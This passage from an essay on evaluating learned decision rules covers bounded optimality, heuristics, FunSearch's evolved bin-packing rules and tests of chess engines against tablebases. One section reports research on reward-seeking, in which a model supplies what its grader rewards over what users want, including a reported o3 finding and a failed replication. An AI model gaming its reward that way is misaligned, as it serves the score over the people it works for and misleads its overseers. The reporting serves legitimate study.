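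If it is uncertain when the next letter will arrive, the best program may run several procedures in order, from quick and crude to slow and accurate, and use the best answer available when the letter comes. Suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A five-second procedure of quality 0.5 finishes in time half the time, so its average score is 0.25. If a one-second procedure of quality 0.2 runs first, the machine has an answer of quality 0.2 between seconds 1 and 6 and one of quality 0.5 after that. The average score rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different sizes, the best sequence beat the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

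These results assume that the designer already has the best procedures and knows their quality. A learned agent can fall short of the optimum in two ways. Training may not have found the best procedures, or errors in estimating their quality may lead the designer to choose the wrong ones. Russell and Subramanian bound the combined loss. If each learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, then

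$$V(l_{\text{opt}}) - V(l) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q,$$

where $V$ is the average value a program achieves. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence by $\varepsilon_q$ and underrate a better one by the same amount. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.01$, the agent loses at most 0.04. If the optimal program uses $m$ procedures, and the two error limits fail for any one of them with probability at most $\delta$ and $\delta_q$, the bound holds with probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$.

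This guarantee compares a learned rule with the best that its machine could do, but it is hard to use. A developer can measure $\varepsilon_q$ by testing, but measuring $\varepsilon$ requires knowing the best procedure, and theorems that bound it cover only some classes of program. The proof also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Russell and Subramanian call this assumption too restrictive, partly because what an agent learns can change the cases it meets later.

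Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, since a slightly faster chip can change which program is best. They therefore define a looser version. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the worst result of program $l$ on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n),$$

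where $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast. In other words, a faster machine is all the program needs to match any rival. Computer scientists' usual notion of an efficient algorithm, which ignores constant factors in running time, is a special case.

With this much slack, one program can handle any deadline without knowing it in advance. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another, and keeps the best answer so far. The runs with budgets up to $b$ seconds take less than $2b$ seconds in total, and the next run finishes before $4b$. So if an interruption comes at time $t$, the last finished run had a budget of more than $t/4$. On a machine four times as fast, that run does at least as well as the best program for a deadline of $t$ on the original machine.

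### The regress problem

Someone also has to decide how much effort to put into finding a good program. A person saving for retirement must choose how much to save. Because thinking takes time, they must also choose how to make that decision, perhaps with a detailed model or a rule of thumb, and this choice takes thought too. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem. If every decision needs an optimal decision about how to make it, the series of decisions never ends.

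One way to stop the chain, in the spirit of Simon's procedural rationality, is to count any action as rational if sensible deliberation produced it. Thorstad objects that this hides real mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many intelligent people will say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Their habit of not checking easy sums may be an excellent one, since checking everything would take too long, but it still leads them to a wrong answer here.

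Satisficing does not stop the regress either, because somebody has to choose the level that counts as good enough. Thorstad also thinks satisficing permits too much. It allows a seller who is content with a certain price for a house to turn down a higher offer that would take no extra time and add no risk.

Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. An action is rational if no available action has a higher expected value, and a method of deciding is rational if no available method has a higher expected value after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. The two verdicts can differ, and nobody has to settle all the levels together. People face a decision only where they have real options, usually at the first few levels, and at some point the best option is to stop deliberating.

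The delivery firm's learned rule once chose a route 125% longer than necessary. Although that route was a bad decision, adopting the rule may still have been sensible if long days cost the firm only overtime. The firm should decide whether to demand proof in the same way, by considering whether the time and money would do more good elsewhere.

### What coherence arguments require

Coherence arguments in philosophy may appear to show that a sound decision-maker must write down probabilities and values and maximise the expected result. In a well-known example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and be three pence poorer.

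Clifton and DiGiovanni, in *Winning isn't enough*, point out that these arguments constrain behaviour, not the procedure that produces it. The arguments conclude that people whose choices fit no set of probabilities and values are disposed to act in ways that are certain to leave them worse off than they could have been. They don't establish how anyone should arrive at choices that do fit, and the probabilities that fit those choices may have nothing to do with what the person believes.

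A coherence argument rules out little in the case of the shop that did not know whether demand ran from 80 to 120 units or from 40 to 160. A manager who thinks the two ranges equally likely calculates an order of 118 units. A colleague who always adds 18% to average demand places the same order without using probabilities, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. Adding 30% is coherent too, since 130 units is the best order for someone who gives the wide range a probability of 80%. Every order from 112 to 136 is best for some probability. The argument does exclude an order of 105, which costs more than 112 under both ranges.

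A procedure can even reject precise probabilities and still be coherent. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a rule that uses a set of probability assignments to determine which plans are permissible, picks one of those plans and never suffers a sure loss. A learned rule can therefore be coherent without calculating expected value internally. It can also be assessed even if it has no beliefs or goals. On what Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, calls the thin conception of rationality, an assessor asks how well an agent's behaviour serves what is good for it, and can use their own probabilities and values to answer.

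Many rules are coherent, and Clifton and DiGiovanni see limits to using performance to choose among them. Theorems in which regret shrinks with experience assume that the agent sees the outcomes it cares about and can keep trying after a mistake. A good track record is evidence for a rule only if whatever made the rule succeed before still applies. For example, gut feeling may be a good guide to other people's character but a bad guide to share prices, so its success with people would not be a reason to trust it on share prices.

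### When only the procedure can be judged

In some decisions, nobody can estimate the outcomes that matter most. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) start from the view that most of an action's expected value lies in its effects on the distant future. Getting up early might make someone more productive, and their work might influence people who shape later generations, for better or worse. Because nobody can tell which, nobody knows whether getting up early is the best action.

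Thorstad and Mogensen argue that people can still judge how to decide, and give three examples. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence, compare many options and model their long-term effects in detail. Someone with 500 dollars should hand the choice to an organisation with more resources or, failing that, do a hurried version of the same analysis. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and choose quickly, based on the short-term effects.

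Part of the justification is that analysis takes effort, which small stakes do not repay. Another part is statistical. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{irreducible error} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Variance here means how much the predictions would change if the analyst fitted the model to a different sample. A model of how long cars last will usually predict worse if it includes the driver's weight, because the extra variable increases variance more than it reduces bias. Investors who weight their assets equally benefit from the same effect, and people who ignore faint clues about the distant future may too.

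Thorstad and Mogensen, like Simon, distinguish the quality of a procedure from the quality of the choice it produces. Their three verdicts are plausible, but they rest on intuition. Clifton and DiGiovanni object to this kind of support in general, because if consequences are what make a decision good, the feeling that a way of deciding is sensible does not show that it leads to good consequences. Thorstad's later test is also hard to apply here, since a method's expected value depends on the same distant effects that nobody can estimate. When a learned rule has such effects, a reviewer can still catch carelessness by checking whether the rule uses enough information for the stakes and avoids fitting noise, but passing these checks does not show that the rule does good.

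### Conjectures backed by experiment

A precise claim that nobody has proved but many people have tried to refute falls between a proof and a bare test score. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth distinguishes researchers who use mathematical models to understand agents from those who intend to turn their theory into a working system. Kosoy replied that these are the ends of a spectrum.

The strongest theoretical support for a system is a theorem about the exact code that will run. The next strongest is a theorem, or at least a conjecture, about an impractical algorithm that closely resembles the code. A weaker kind is theory about an algorithm that only inspired the one in use, as table-based reinforcement learning inspired versions that replace the table with a neural network. The weakest kind comes from a model like AIXI, which barely resembles any real system. Kosoy wants the support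 for safety arguments to be as close to the strongest kind as possible. One commenter thought it unrealistic to expect anything better than the two weakest kinds.

Heuristics need not push a system all the way to the weak end. If a developer cannot prove the property that a heuristic must have, Kosoy suggests stating it as a conjecture and supporting it with experiments. The delivery firm might conjecture that its learned rule never exceeds the shortest route by more than 50% on any map with up to 30 stops. It could then generate thousands of maps, compute the shortest routes and look for an exception. The conjecture has the same form as a guarantee, so it has a definite scope, and a single exception refutes it. (The rule's 125% day would have done so if that day had 30 stops or fewer.)

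Mathematicians already rely on conjectures in this way. The limits on approximation ratios, for example, assume that P differs from NP. But people have tried and failed for decades to refute that conjecture, whereas a claim about a particular neural network may have been tested for only a week. Kosoy also suggests designing the system so that a bad heuristic can do little harm, such as by accepting a suggestion only if it comes with a proof of validity.

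### Conditions that favour each answer

The first consideration is the stakes, because they determine how rare a failure has to be. Suppose a learned rule saves a company $200 a day but might one day cause an accident that costs $1 million. The rule is worth using only if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 5,000 a day. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the company would need about 15,000 days, or 41 years, without an accident. If the accident would cost only $10,000, the break-even chance would be 1 in 50 a day, and 150 days without an accident would be enough. A proof that the rule can't cause the accident is therefore very valuable in the first case but adds little in the second, where testing is practical.

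The stakes are lower when a mistake can be undone. If the company can notice the error within an hour and reverse it, the million-dollar loss may shrink to a few hundred dollars, and trial and error becomes a sensible way to learn. Trial and error won't work with the two buttons, because the first mistake can't be undone.

Frequent feedback that measures what matters favours testing a rule over requiring a proof. A company with 100 vehicles collects 15,000 vehicle-days in five months, although these count as separate tests only if no shared fault could affect all the vehicles on the same day. A track record provides little evidence when feedback takes decades to arrive or measures only a proxy for what matters. The case for a proof is then stronger, but the risk is also greater that the proof rests on an assumption nobody can check.

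The last condition is whether a useful guarantee is available. The delivery firm can get one today by using Christofides' method, but its routes will be longer on average. Whether the guarantee is worth the extra distance is an ordinary business decision. Sometimes nobody knows how to prove anything useful about any rule good enough for the job. Insisting on a guarantee then means keeping the existing rule, which is reasonable if that rule is tolerable. If the existing rule is also dangerous, and mistakes are serious and permanent, the decision-maker can still ask for a narrower proof, such as one that the learned rule will take only certain actions without a person's approval.

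## Choosing how the rule is built, trained and scored

A developer can still influence how good a rule is when it has no guarantee of being optimal. Before training, the developer chooses the rule's form, the cases it will train on and the score that training is meant to raise. The developer also decides how much computation the finished rule uses for each decision.

### Simple and detailed rules

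A detailed rule can follow real differences between cases, but it has more numbers to estimate from the same data. Suppose a firm wants to predict how long a van will take on each of ten routes. It can average the past trips on each route separately, or use one average for all ten. Let $y$ be the time of a new trip, $f$ the route's true average, $\sigma^2$ the variance of trips around that average, and $\hat f$ the prediction, which depends on the trips the firm happened to record. The expected squared error is

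$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f)^2] = \sigma^2 + (f - \mathbb{E}[\hat f])^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[\hat f])^2\big].$$

The three terms are again irreducible error, squared bias and variance. The cross terms vanish because the new trip's deviation from the average is unrelated to the old records, and because the prediction's deviations from its own mean average to zero.

Suppose trips on one route vary by about 10 minutes, so $\sigma^2 = 100$, and the true averages of the ten routes typically lie 3 minutes from their common average. With four recorded trips per route, a separate average for each route has no bias and a variance of 100/4 = 25, which added to $\sigma^2$ gives a total of 125. The common average has a squared bias of 9 but a variance of only 100/40 = 2.5, for a total of 111.5. With 20 trips per route, the separate average does better, with a total of 105 against 109.5. The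 two methods tie at ten trips. A compromise does better than either. With four trips per route, putting two sevenths of the weight on the route's own average and the rest on the common one lowers the total to 108.9.

These figures measure prediction accuracy. If the firm only wants to pick the quickest route, the common average is useless however small its squared error, because it predicts the same time for all ten routes.

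The best-known evidence for simple rules concerns take-the-best, a heuristic that the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 for questions such as which of two cities is larger. It goes through yes-or-no cues (is the city a capital? does it have a top football team?), starting with the most reliable. It picks the city with a "yes" on the first cue where the two differ and ignores the remaining cues. Linear regression instead fits a weight to every cue and adds up the weighted cues.

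In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared regression with take-the-best on 20 datasets, fitting each method to half of the data and testing it on the other half. On the pairs used for fitting, regression was correct about 77% of the time and take-the-best about 75%. On new pairs, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%, although take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues out of 7.7. Regression lost more accuracy because it had fitted accidents of the sample, which is the kind of error the variance term measures.

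Critics have shown that this is weaker evidence for ignoring information than it appears. The test reduced numerical cues to yes or no, which removed detail that regression could have used. Regression caught up when it was given the original numbers. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the city question with neural networks, decision trees and a method that compares new cases with remembered ones. Take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than the others. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that Bayesian inference becomes take-the-best when its prior is infinitely strong, and ordinary regression when the prior has no influence. In all their simulations a prior of intermediate strength performed best, as in the van example. If the extra cues are freely available, a developer should therefore shrink a detailed rule towards a simple one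 before considering dropping the detail.

Gathering cues usually takes time or other resources. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, used reinforcement learning to find the best heuristics for such cases. Their task offers six gambles, each with a payoff for each of four possible outcomes. The player knows how likely each outcome is, but the 24 payoffs are hidden, and revealing one costs a fixed fee. They treated the search for information as a separate decision problem, in which the player at each step either reveals another payoff or stops and takes the gamble that looks best. The score was the chosen gamble's payoff minus the fees.

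They trained a rule for each of 50 versions of the task, then sorted the rules' click sequences into groups. One group matched take-the-best, which here means comparing all the gambles only on the most likely outcome. Another matched the full calculation of every gamble's expected payoff. Two more groups matched no heuristic that psychologists had described. In one, the rule looks at payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops at the first that is high enough. In the other, the rule starts the same way and then checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

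Krueger and colleagues then gave the same 50 versions to 2,368 people. They used all four strategies and varied them between versions much as the trained rule did, but earned only 57% as many points. Using the wrong strategy on a given trial accounted for 63% of the shortfall, and more than half of that came from gambling at random without looking at anything. The trained rule is only approximately optimal, and only for this task, with its known probabilities and fixed fees.

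### Rules for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Computing centres face a version of the problem when they assign jobs to machines.

Best Fit is a heuristic that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, and opens a new bin only when no open bin has room. It has a guarantee: Dósa and Sgall, in *Optimal analysis of Best Fit bin packing*, prove that it never uses more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins, rounded down. A slightly weaker version has a short proof. Give each item a weight equal to 6/5 of its size (as a fraction of a bin), plus a bonus of up to 0.4 if it is large. No bin can hold items weighing more than 1.7 in total, so all the items together weigh at most 1.7 times the optimal number of bins. Best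 Fit's own bins hold a weight of at least 1 on average, apart from three at most. Hence

$$\text{BF} - 3 \le \text{total weight} \le 1.7 \cdot \text{OPT}.$$

Getting rid of the 3 took researchers about 40 years.

Best Fit's ratio cannot be lower than 1.7. Suppose ten items of about a sixth of a bin arrive, then ten of about a third, then ten of just over a half. An optimal packing uses ten bins, each holding one item of each size. If the smaller sizes differ from a sixth and a third by suitable tiny amounts, Best Fit packs the first ten items into two bins, the next ten into five, and the last ten into a bin each, for a total of 17. Even a method that sees all the items in advance cannot efficiently guarantee a ratio below 3/2 unless P equals NP, as *A Tight 2-Approximation Algorithm for the Bin Packing Problem with Setups* (2025) notes.

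In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which automatically searches for programs by using a language model to write variants. For bin packing, each variant is a short function that scores every bin with room for the new item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if there is a tie. FunSearch evolved one such rule, c12, on 20 sequences of 120 items. The bins had a capacity of 150, and the item sizes were whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100.

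| Room left in the bin after adding the item | Number c12 gives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | First choice |
| 3 | 3 | Next choice |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | Next choice |
| 6 or 7 | 1 | Last of the tight fits |
| 8 or 9 | 0.90 | Never chosen |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 | Never chosen |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 | Never chosen |
| 16 to 21 (three lines of code) | 0.98 | Never chosen |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | Chosen if there is no tight fit |

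An empty bin is always available, and an item of 100 or less leaves at least 50 units of room in it, so an empty bin always gets 0.99. A bin that would end up with 8 to 21 units of room can never beat that. Six of the code's tests therefore have no effect on any decision, as Herrmann and Pallez (2025) point out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*.

The gap between 7 and 22 makes sense for these sizes. No item is smaller than 20, so if a bin has 10 units of room left, they are wasted. It can be better to open another bin and wait for an item that fits more tightly. A bin with 80 units free needs an item of 73 to 80 to end up with 7 or less, and 8 of the 81 possible sizes qualify. If no other bin takes these items first, the chance that at least one arrives is 96% over the next 30 items but only 27% over the next three. Waiting therefore helps in a long sequence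 but fails when few items remain.

Herrmann and Pallez tested c12 on 1,000 sequences of 500 items from the distribution it was trained on. They found that it used 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, but did worse than Best Fit on sequences of fewer than about 90 items.

FunSearch's developers had argued that evolved programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez largely accept this for c12, but not for c14, which FunSearch evolved for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes that cluster around 40. The code for c14 is only a few lines long, but its last step subtracts the neighbouring bin's number from each bin's number, which makes its choices hard to predict from the code. Herrmann and Pallez effectively had to treat c14 as a black box, running it beside a standard heuristic and comparing their decisions item by item. They found that c14 takes a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise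 it usually picks the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units of room, a figure that does not appear in the code, and opens a new bin if there is none.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a replacement with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. If the item would leave at most $a$ units of room in some bin, the rule uses the fullest such bin. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would keep at least $b$ units of room, which may be a new one. With $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, this rule used 0.7% fewer bins than c12 on c12's own distribution. A variant that picks the emptiest bin in the second step beat c14 by 0.1% on c14's own distribution. Choosing the two numbers took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needs up to millions of calls to a language model. Herrmann and Pallez concede that it helped to know in advance that something better than Best Fit existed. This suggests that automated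 search is useful for finding out whether an improvement is possible, before looking for a simpler rule that achieves it.

### The cases it trains on

Suppose 100 items of size 70 arrive. The first goes into an empty bin and leaves 80 units of room. Putting the second in the same bin would leave 10 units, which c12 scores at 0.95, but it scores an empty bin at 0.99. So c12 opens a new bin for the second item and for every item after it. It uses 100 bins, while Best Fit uses 50, which is optimal.

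c12 also wastes bins when the items are only similar in size. Any two items with sizes from 65 to 71 add up to between 130 and 142, which leaves between 8 and 20 units, so c12 never puts two of them in the same bin, whatever their order. All these sizes occur in its training distribution, but a sequence with no other sizes practically never does. A warehouse that one day receives a shipment of similar boxes would need twice as many bins as necessary. Best Fit is guaranteed to use at most 85 bins for any sequence that fits into 50. *A Tight 2-Approximation Algorithm for the Bin Packing Problem with Setups* cites a looser limit of twice the optimum for every rule that opens a new bin only when no open bin has room. c12 sometimes opens a new bin when an open one has room, so the proof does not cover it.

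The simpler replacement is easier to understand, but it is still fitted to the same cases and has the same weakness. Herrmann and Pallez mention that with small items it can use up to $c/(c-b)$ times the optimal number of bins, where $c$ is the capacity, or 1.19 times for $b = 24$. It does worse with items of size 70. A second item would leave 10 units in the bin, which is more than 5 and less than 24, so the replacement puts each item in its own bin and also uses 100 bins.

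Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how well the evolved rules work on cases they weren't evolved for. They ran five rules designed by people and five evolved with language models on 6,064 sequences from 12 datasets, leaving out two datasets that matched the training distributions. Best Fit ranked first overall, c12 second and c14 last, though c12 was not the outright winner on any dataset. On sequences of 10,000 items of the kind it evolved for, c14 used 0.4% more bins than a lower limit on the optimum (the total size of the items divided by the capacity), compared with 4% for Best Fit. Across the 12 datasets, c14's average excess over that limit was 113%, compared with 6% for Best Fit.

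c12 kept its advantage when the sizes stayed between 20 and 100. Sim and colleagues constructed sequences on each of which one rule beat all the others. Of the sequences it did not win, c12 came within 1% of the best result on 20%, compared with 12% for Best Fit.

Tuning the constants in c12 on five sequences from the training distribution raised its excess from 2.5% to 5.2% on a dataset with the same distribution and 1,000 items per sequence. This was slightly worse than Best Fit's 4.9%. The tuning probably overfitted, because five sequences were too few for a rule with about twenty constants.

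The shipment of similar boxes caused a problem because conditions changed after training, while the tuning failed under unchanged conditions because the training sample was too small. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate these two causes mathematically. They define the loss from an action as how much less value it yields than the best action in the same situation, assuming the best choices from then on. A rule's shortfall is the sum of these losses over a task of $H$ steps. The "rational risk gap" is the difference between the average shortfalls in deployment and in training. They split this gap into an extrinsic part, caused by changed conditions, and an intrinsic part, caused by learning from a limited number of episodes (complete runs through the task).

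The extrinsic part is at most

$$L_s H\, W_1(p_0^\dagger, p_0) + H^2 L_s (L_p+1)\, W_1(p^\dagger, p).$$

$p_0$ is the distribution of starting situations in training, and $p$ describes how each action leads to the next situation. A dagger marks the deployment version of each. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $L_s$ limits how fast value changes between similar situations, and $L_p$ limits how much a change in the dynamics can shift the situations the rule is applied to. Because of the $H^2$ factor, doubling a task's length quadruples the possible harm from changed dynamics.

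The limit on the intrinsic part has three terms. One grows with the flexibility of the functions that the rule can learn, and another shrinks with the square root of the number of training episodes. The third depends on the number of available actions and does not shrink with more training, so the limit stays above zero however long training continues under unchanged conditions.

The theorem assumes that training episodes are independent and that a small change in the rule has only a small effect on which situations arise. It also assumes that value changes smoothly between similar situations, which is a poor match for bin packing, since one unit of room can decide whether an item fits. Finally, the rule must change very little from one episode to the next. With six actions and 10,000 episodes, its action probabilities may move by only about 0.0002 per episode. The rule can still change greatly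 over the whole of training, but not in sudden jumps.

Qian and colleagues tested the predictions with one standard learning algorithm on two toy problems, driving a taxi around a small grid and walking along a cliff edge without falling off. Each result is an average of five runs. They replaced a share of the agent's actions with random ones during training, then measured the gap without the random actions. The gap grew as that share increased. A penalty on large network weights, which limits flexibility, reduced the average gap from 35 to 15 in the taxi problem and from 207 to 150 on the cliff. Varying the environment during training also helped. These results support the direction of the predicted effects, though the unpenalised taxi runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 23) that five of them are weak evidence. The results do not show that the limits are close to the actual gap.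 Anyone using the measure should also look at the training shortfall, since a rule that is equally bad in training and in deployment has a gap of zero.

For c12, the obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of sizes and lengths, perhaps adding sequences found by searching for failures. The better action must also come up often enough for training to reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a familiar key usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. The models learned first from example decisions and then through reinforcement learning. When one example in 23 showed the switch, nine out of ten runs in one setting learned to make it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the optimal rule. When the switch was much rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' tendency to use the key and left them worse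 than before.

### What the score rewards

FunSearch scored each rule by the number of bins it used, averaged over the training sequences. Suppose that c12 uses 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on ordinary days and twice as many on days with a shipment of similar boxes. Then c12 has the better average as long as fewer than one day in 51 has such a shipment. Even at that rate, a training set of 20 days would probably include no such shipment.

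A different score can reverse the choice. If one day in 100 is bad, c12 uses about 1% fewer bins on average. But on the worst 5% of days it uses about 18% more, so a developer who trained for the tail average would reject it. The right score depends on whether the warehouse can get extra bins on short notice.

Scoring the rule by its real cost matters just as much. For the shop with the perishable product, a network trained to minimise squared error would learn to order the average demand, which is too low for the same reason that the quadratic approximation fit poorly. Training on the shop's actual costs would correct this without changing the network or the data.

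Training can also change behavior that the score doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small table-based rule. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common during training, although it earned no reward. It became rarer when it was correlated with poor quality, and training could not change how common it was when no available action had it. In bin packing, a rule that leaves bins part-filled until an item fits tightly has to keep those bins open. FunSearch's score did not penalize this, but it would be a drawback in a warehouse with little floor space.

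Training language models on a wider range of cases may have a side effect of this kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, whether or not the user wants it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

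The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in training more strongly favored what the grader would reward when that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The prediction is therefore a reason to check a broadly trained model on cases where the score and the intended goal conflict, but not a reason to keep training narrow, since the failures of c12 and c14 outside their training conditions are well documented.

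### Computation at the moment of decision

A rule can do all its computation in training, as c12 does, and then only look up numbers when it acts. It can also gather information or calculate before each action, which is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and resources used.

In the gambling task of Krueger and colleagues, the value of a single click is easy to work out. Suppose that payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the player has not looked at anything yet. Clicking reveals what one gamble pays under an outcome with probability $p$. If the payoff is positive, the player takes that gamble, and if it is negative, one of the others, whose expected payoff is still zero. The average gain is

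$$\frac{p\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,p\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 50$, a click on an outcome with a 70% chance is worth 14 points, and a click on one with a 10% chance is worth 2. If the fee is 1 point, both are worth making. If it is 4, only the first is, and a player who follows this arithmetic looks at the likeliest outcome alone, as take-the-best does. (The formula looks only one click ahead, so it undervalues clicks that pay off in combination. The learning algorithm that Krueger and colleagues used estimates a value between that of one click and that of knowing everything.)

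The trained rules followed the same pattern, usually computing every expected payoff when clicks were free and almost never otherwise. They used take-the-best more as one outcome came to dominate the rest, and moved to the version that stops at the first good payoff as the fee rose. People adapted in the same directions but made 3.8 fewer clicks on average. Part of the difference may be rational, because moving a mouse and thinking about numbers take effort that the fee did not include.

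A little computation while packing would also fix c12's worst failure. The rule could check whether any of the first 30 items had a size between 73 and 80, and switch to Best Fit if none did. In the training distribution there is only a 4% chance of seeing no such item, so their absence suggests that conditions have changed. In the sequence of 100 items of size 70, the rule would have opened 30 bins with one item in each before switching. Best Fit would then put the next 30 items into those bins and the last 40 into 20 new ones, for a total of 50, which is the optimum. However, the rule would also switch unnecessarily in about 4% of ordinary sequences, giving up a saving of around 2% in each.

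## Comparing the rule with exact solutions, lower bounds and an existing rule

A hundred items of size 70 fit into 50 bins of capacity 150 and no fewer, so c12 clearly wastes 50 bins on them. With hundreds of items of mixed sizes, 104 bins could be the best possible result or a poor one. If an exact solution is available, a tester can calculate the rule's optimality gap. If only a lower bound on the optimum is available, the tester can calculate the largest possible gap. Without either, the tester can still compare the new rule with the one it would replace.

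### Problems with exact solutions

Programmers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, and endgame tablebases store each position's result under perfect play and the moves that preserve it. Nobody has solved chess from the opening position. Chess engines play strong moves in any position, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that there is usually no guarantee of the moves' quality.

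Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from games against itself. Leela has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. They tested it on all the three-piece and four-piece positions where a wrong move could change the result, apart from trivial endgames. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was acceptable. The six four-piece endgames contain 20.6 million such positions, and the error rates across all of them were:

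| Network | Network alone | With 400 steps of search |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strongest available in May 2021 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endgames.

Performance was worse than these averages on some kinds of position. When a queen faces a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. The strong network on its own threw away about 2% of those draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made mistakes more often in positions whose distance from checkmate was uncommon. This suggests that it had too little practice with rare positions, although Haque and colleagues did not count how often such positions came up in training.

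More search usually improves the choice of move, but a small amount can make it worse. In one position, the network alone ranked the winning move first, but adding search led to a different move until about 2,700 steps. In another, Leela needed about 12,000 steps to find a winning move. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position in which Leela missed the win even after more than a million steps.

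Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added a sample of five-piece endgames and a second engine, Stockfish. Without search, Leela's network erred in 1.3% of won positions and 1.1% of drawn ones, and Stockfish's in 1.5% and 1.7%. The rates are higher than the 0.23% above partly because the networks and endgames differ. The hardest endgame was bishop and knight against pawn, where Leela spoiled 3.4% of the wins and Stockfish 4.3%. All these figures count every position once, whereas real games reach some positions far more often than others. (Where no tablebase exists, a tester can still check whether an engine's evaluations agree with one another, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) does for Leela.)

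Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found much larger gaps in smaller games. They trained agents by self-play on Connect Four and Chomp and compared the agents' moves with those of exact solvers. In Connect Four the agents chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time, but all 60 games contained mistakes. On random positions they were right in 33 of 56. The standard is stricter than in the chess studies because the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones. The agents are also small ones that the researchers trained themselves.

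An agent that plays only opponents like itself can win often while playing badly, so its win record is not a reliable measure of how well it plays. Kong and colleagues also found that, of 814 Connect Four positions that were lost under perfect play, the player to move went on to win 117 (14%) because the opponent made mistakes too.

In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 by 11 board, agents trained without the solver's answers found a winning move only 47% of the time when one existed. Kong and colleagues then added those answers to the training signal. The new agents played 60 perfect games out of 60 from the normal start, but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 random positions. Testing only complete games would have missed those six mistakes. They matter only if something,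 such as an unusual move by the opponent, can lead to those positions.

Learned solvers for Rubik's Cube show how fast such gaps can shrink. On a standard set of 1,000 scrambles, the shortest solutions average 20.64 quarter turns. DeepCubeA, from 2019, found a shortest solution for 60.3% of the scrambles, and its successor EfficientCube did so for 69.6%. (The EfficientCube paper, *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), reports 65.0% for DeepCubeA.) The solver in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) reached 98.4%, averaging 20.67 turns.

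A rule can look worse when judged by its share of optimal answers than by its average gap. DeepCubeA missed the optimum on about 40% of the scrambles, but its solutions averaged 21.50 turns, only 4% above the optimal average. The average is the more useful measure unless someone needs the shortest solution, in which case the share matters more.

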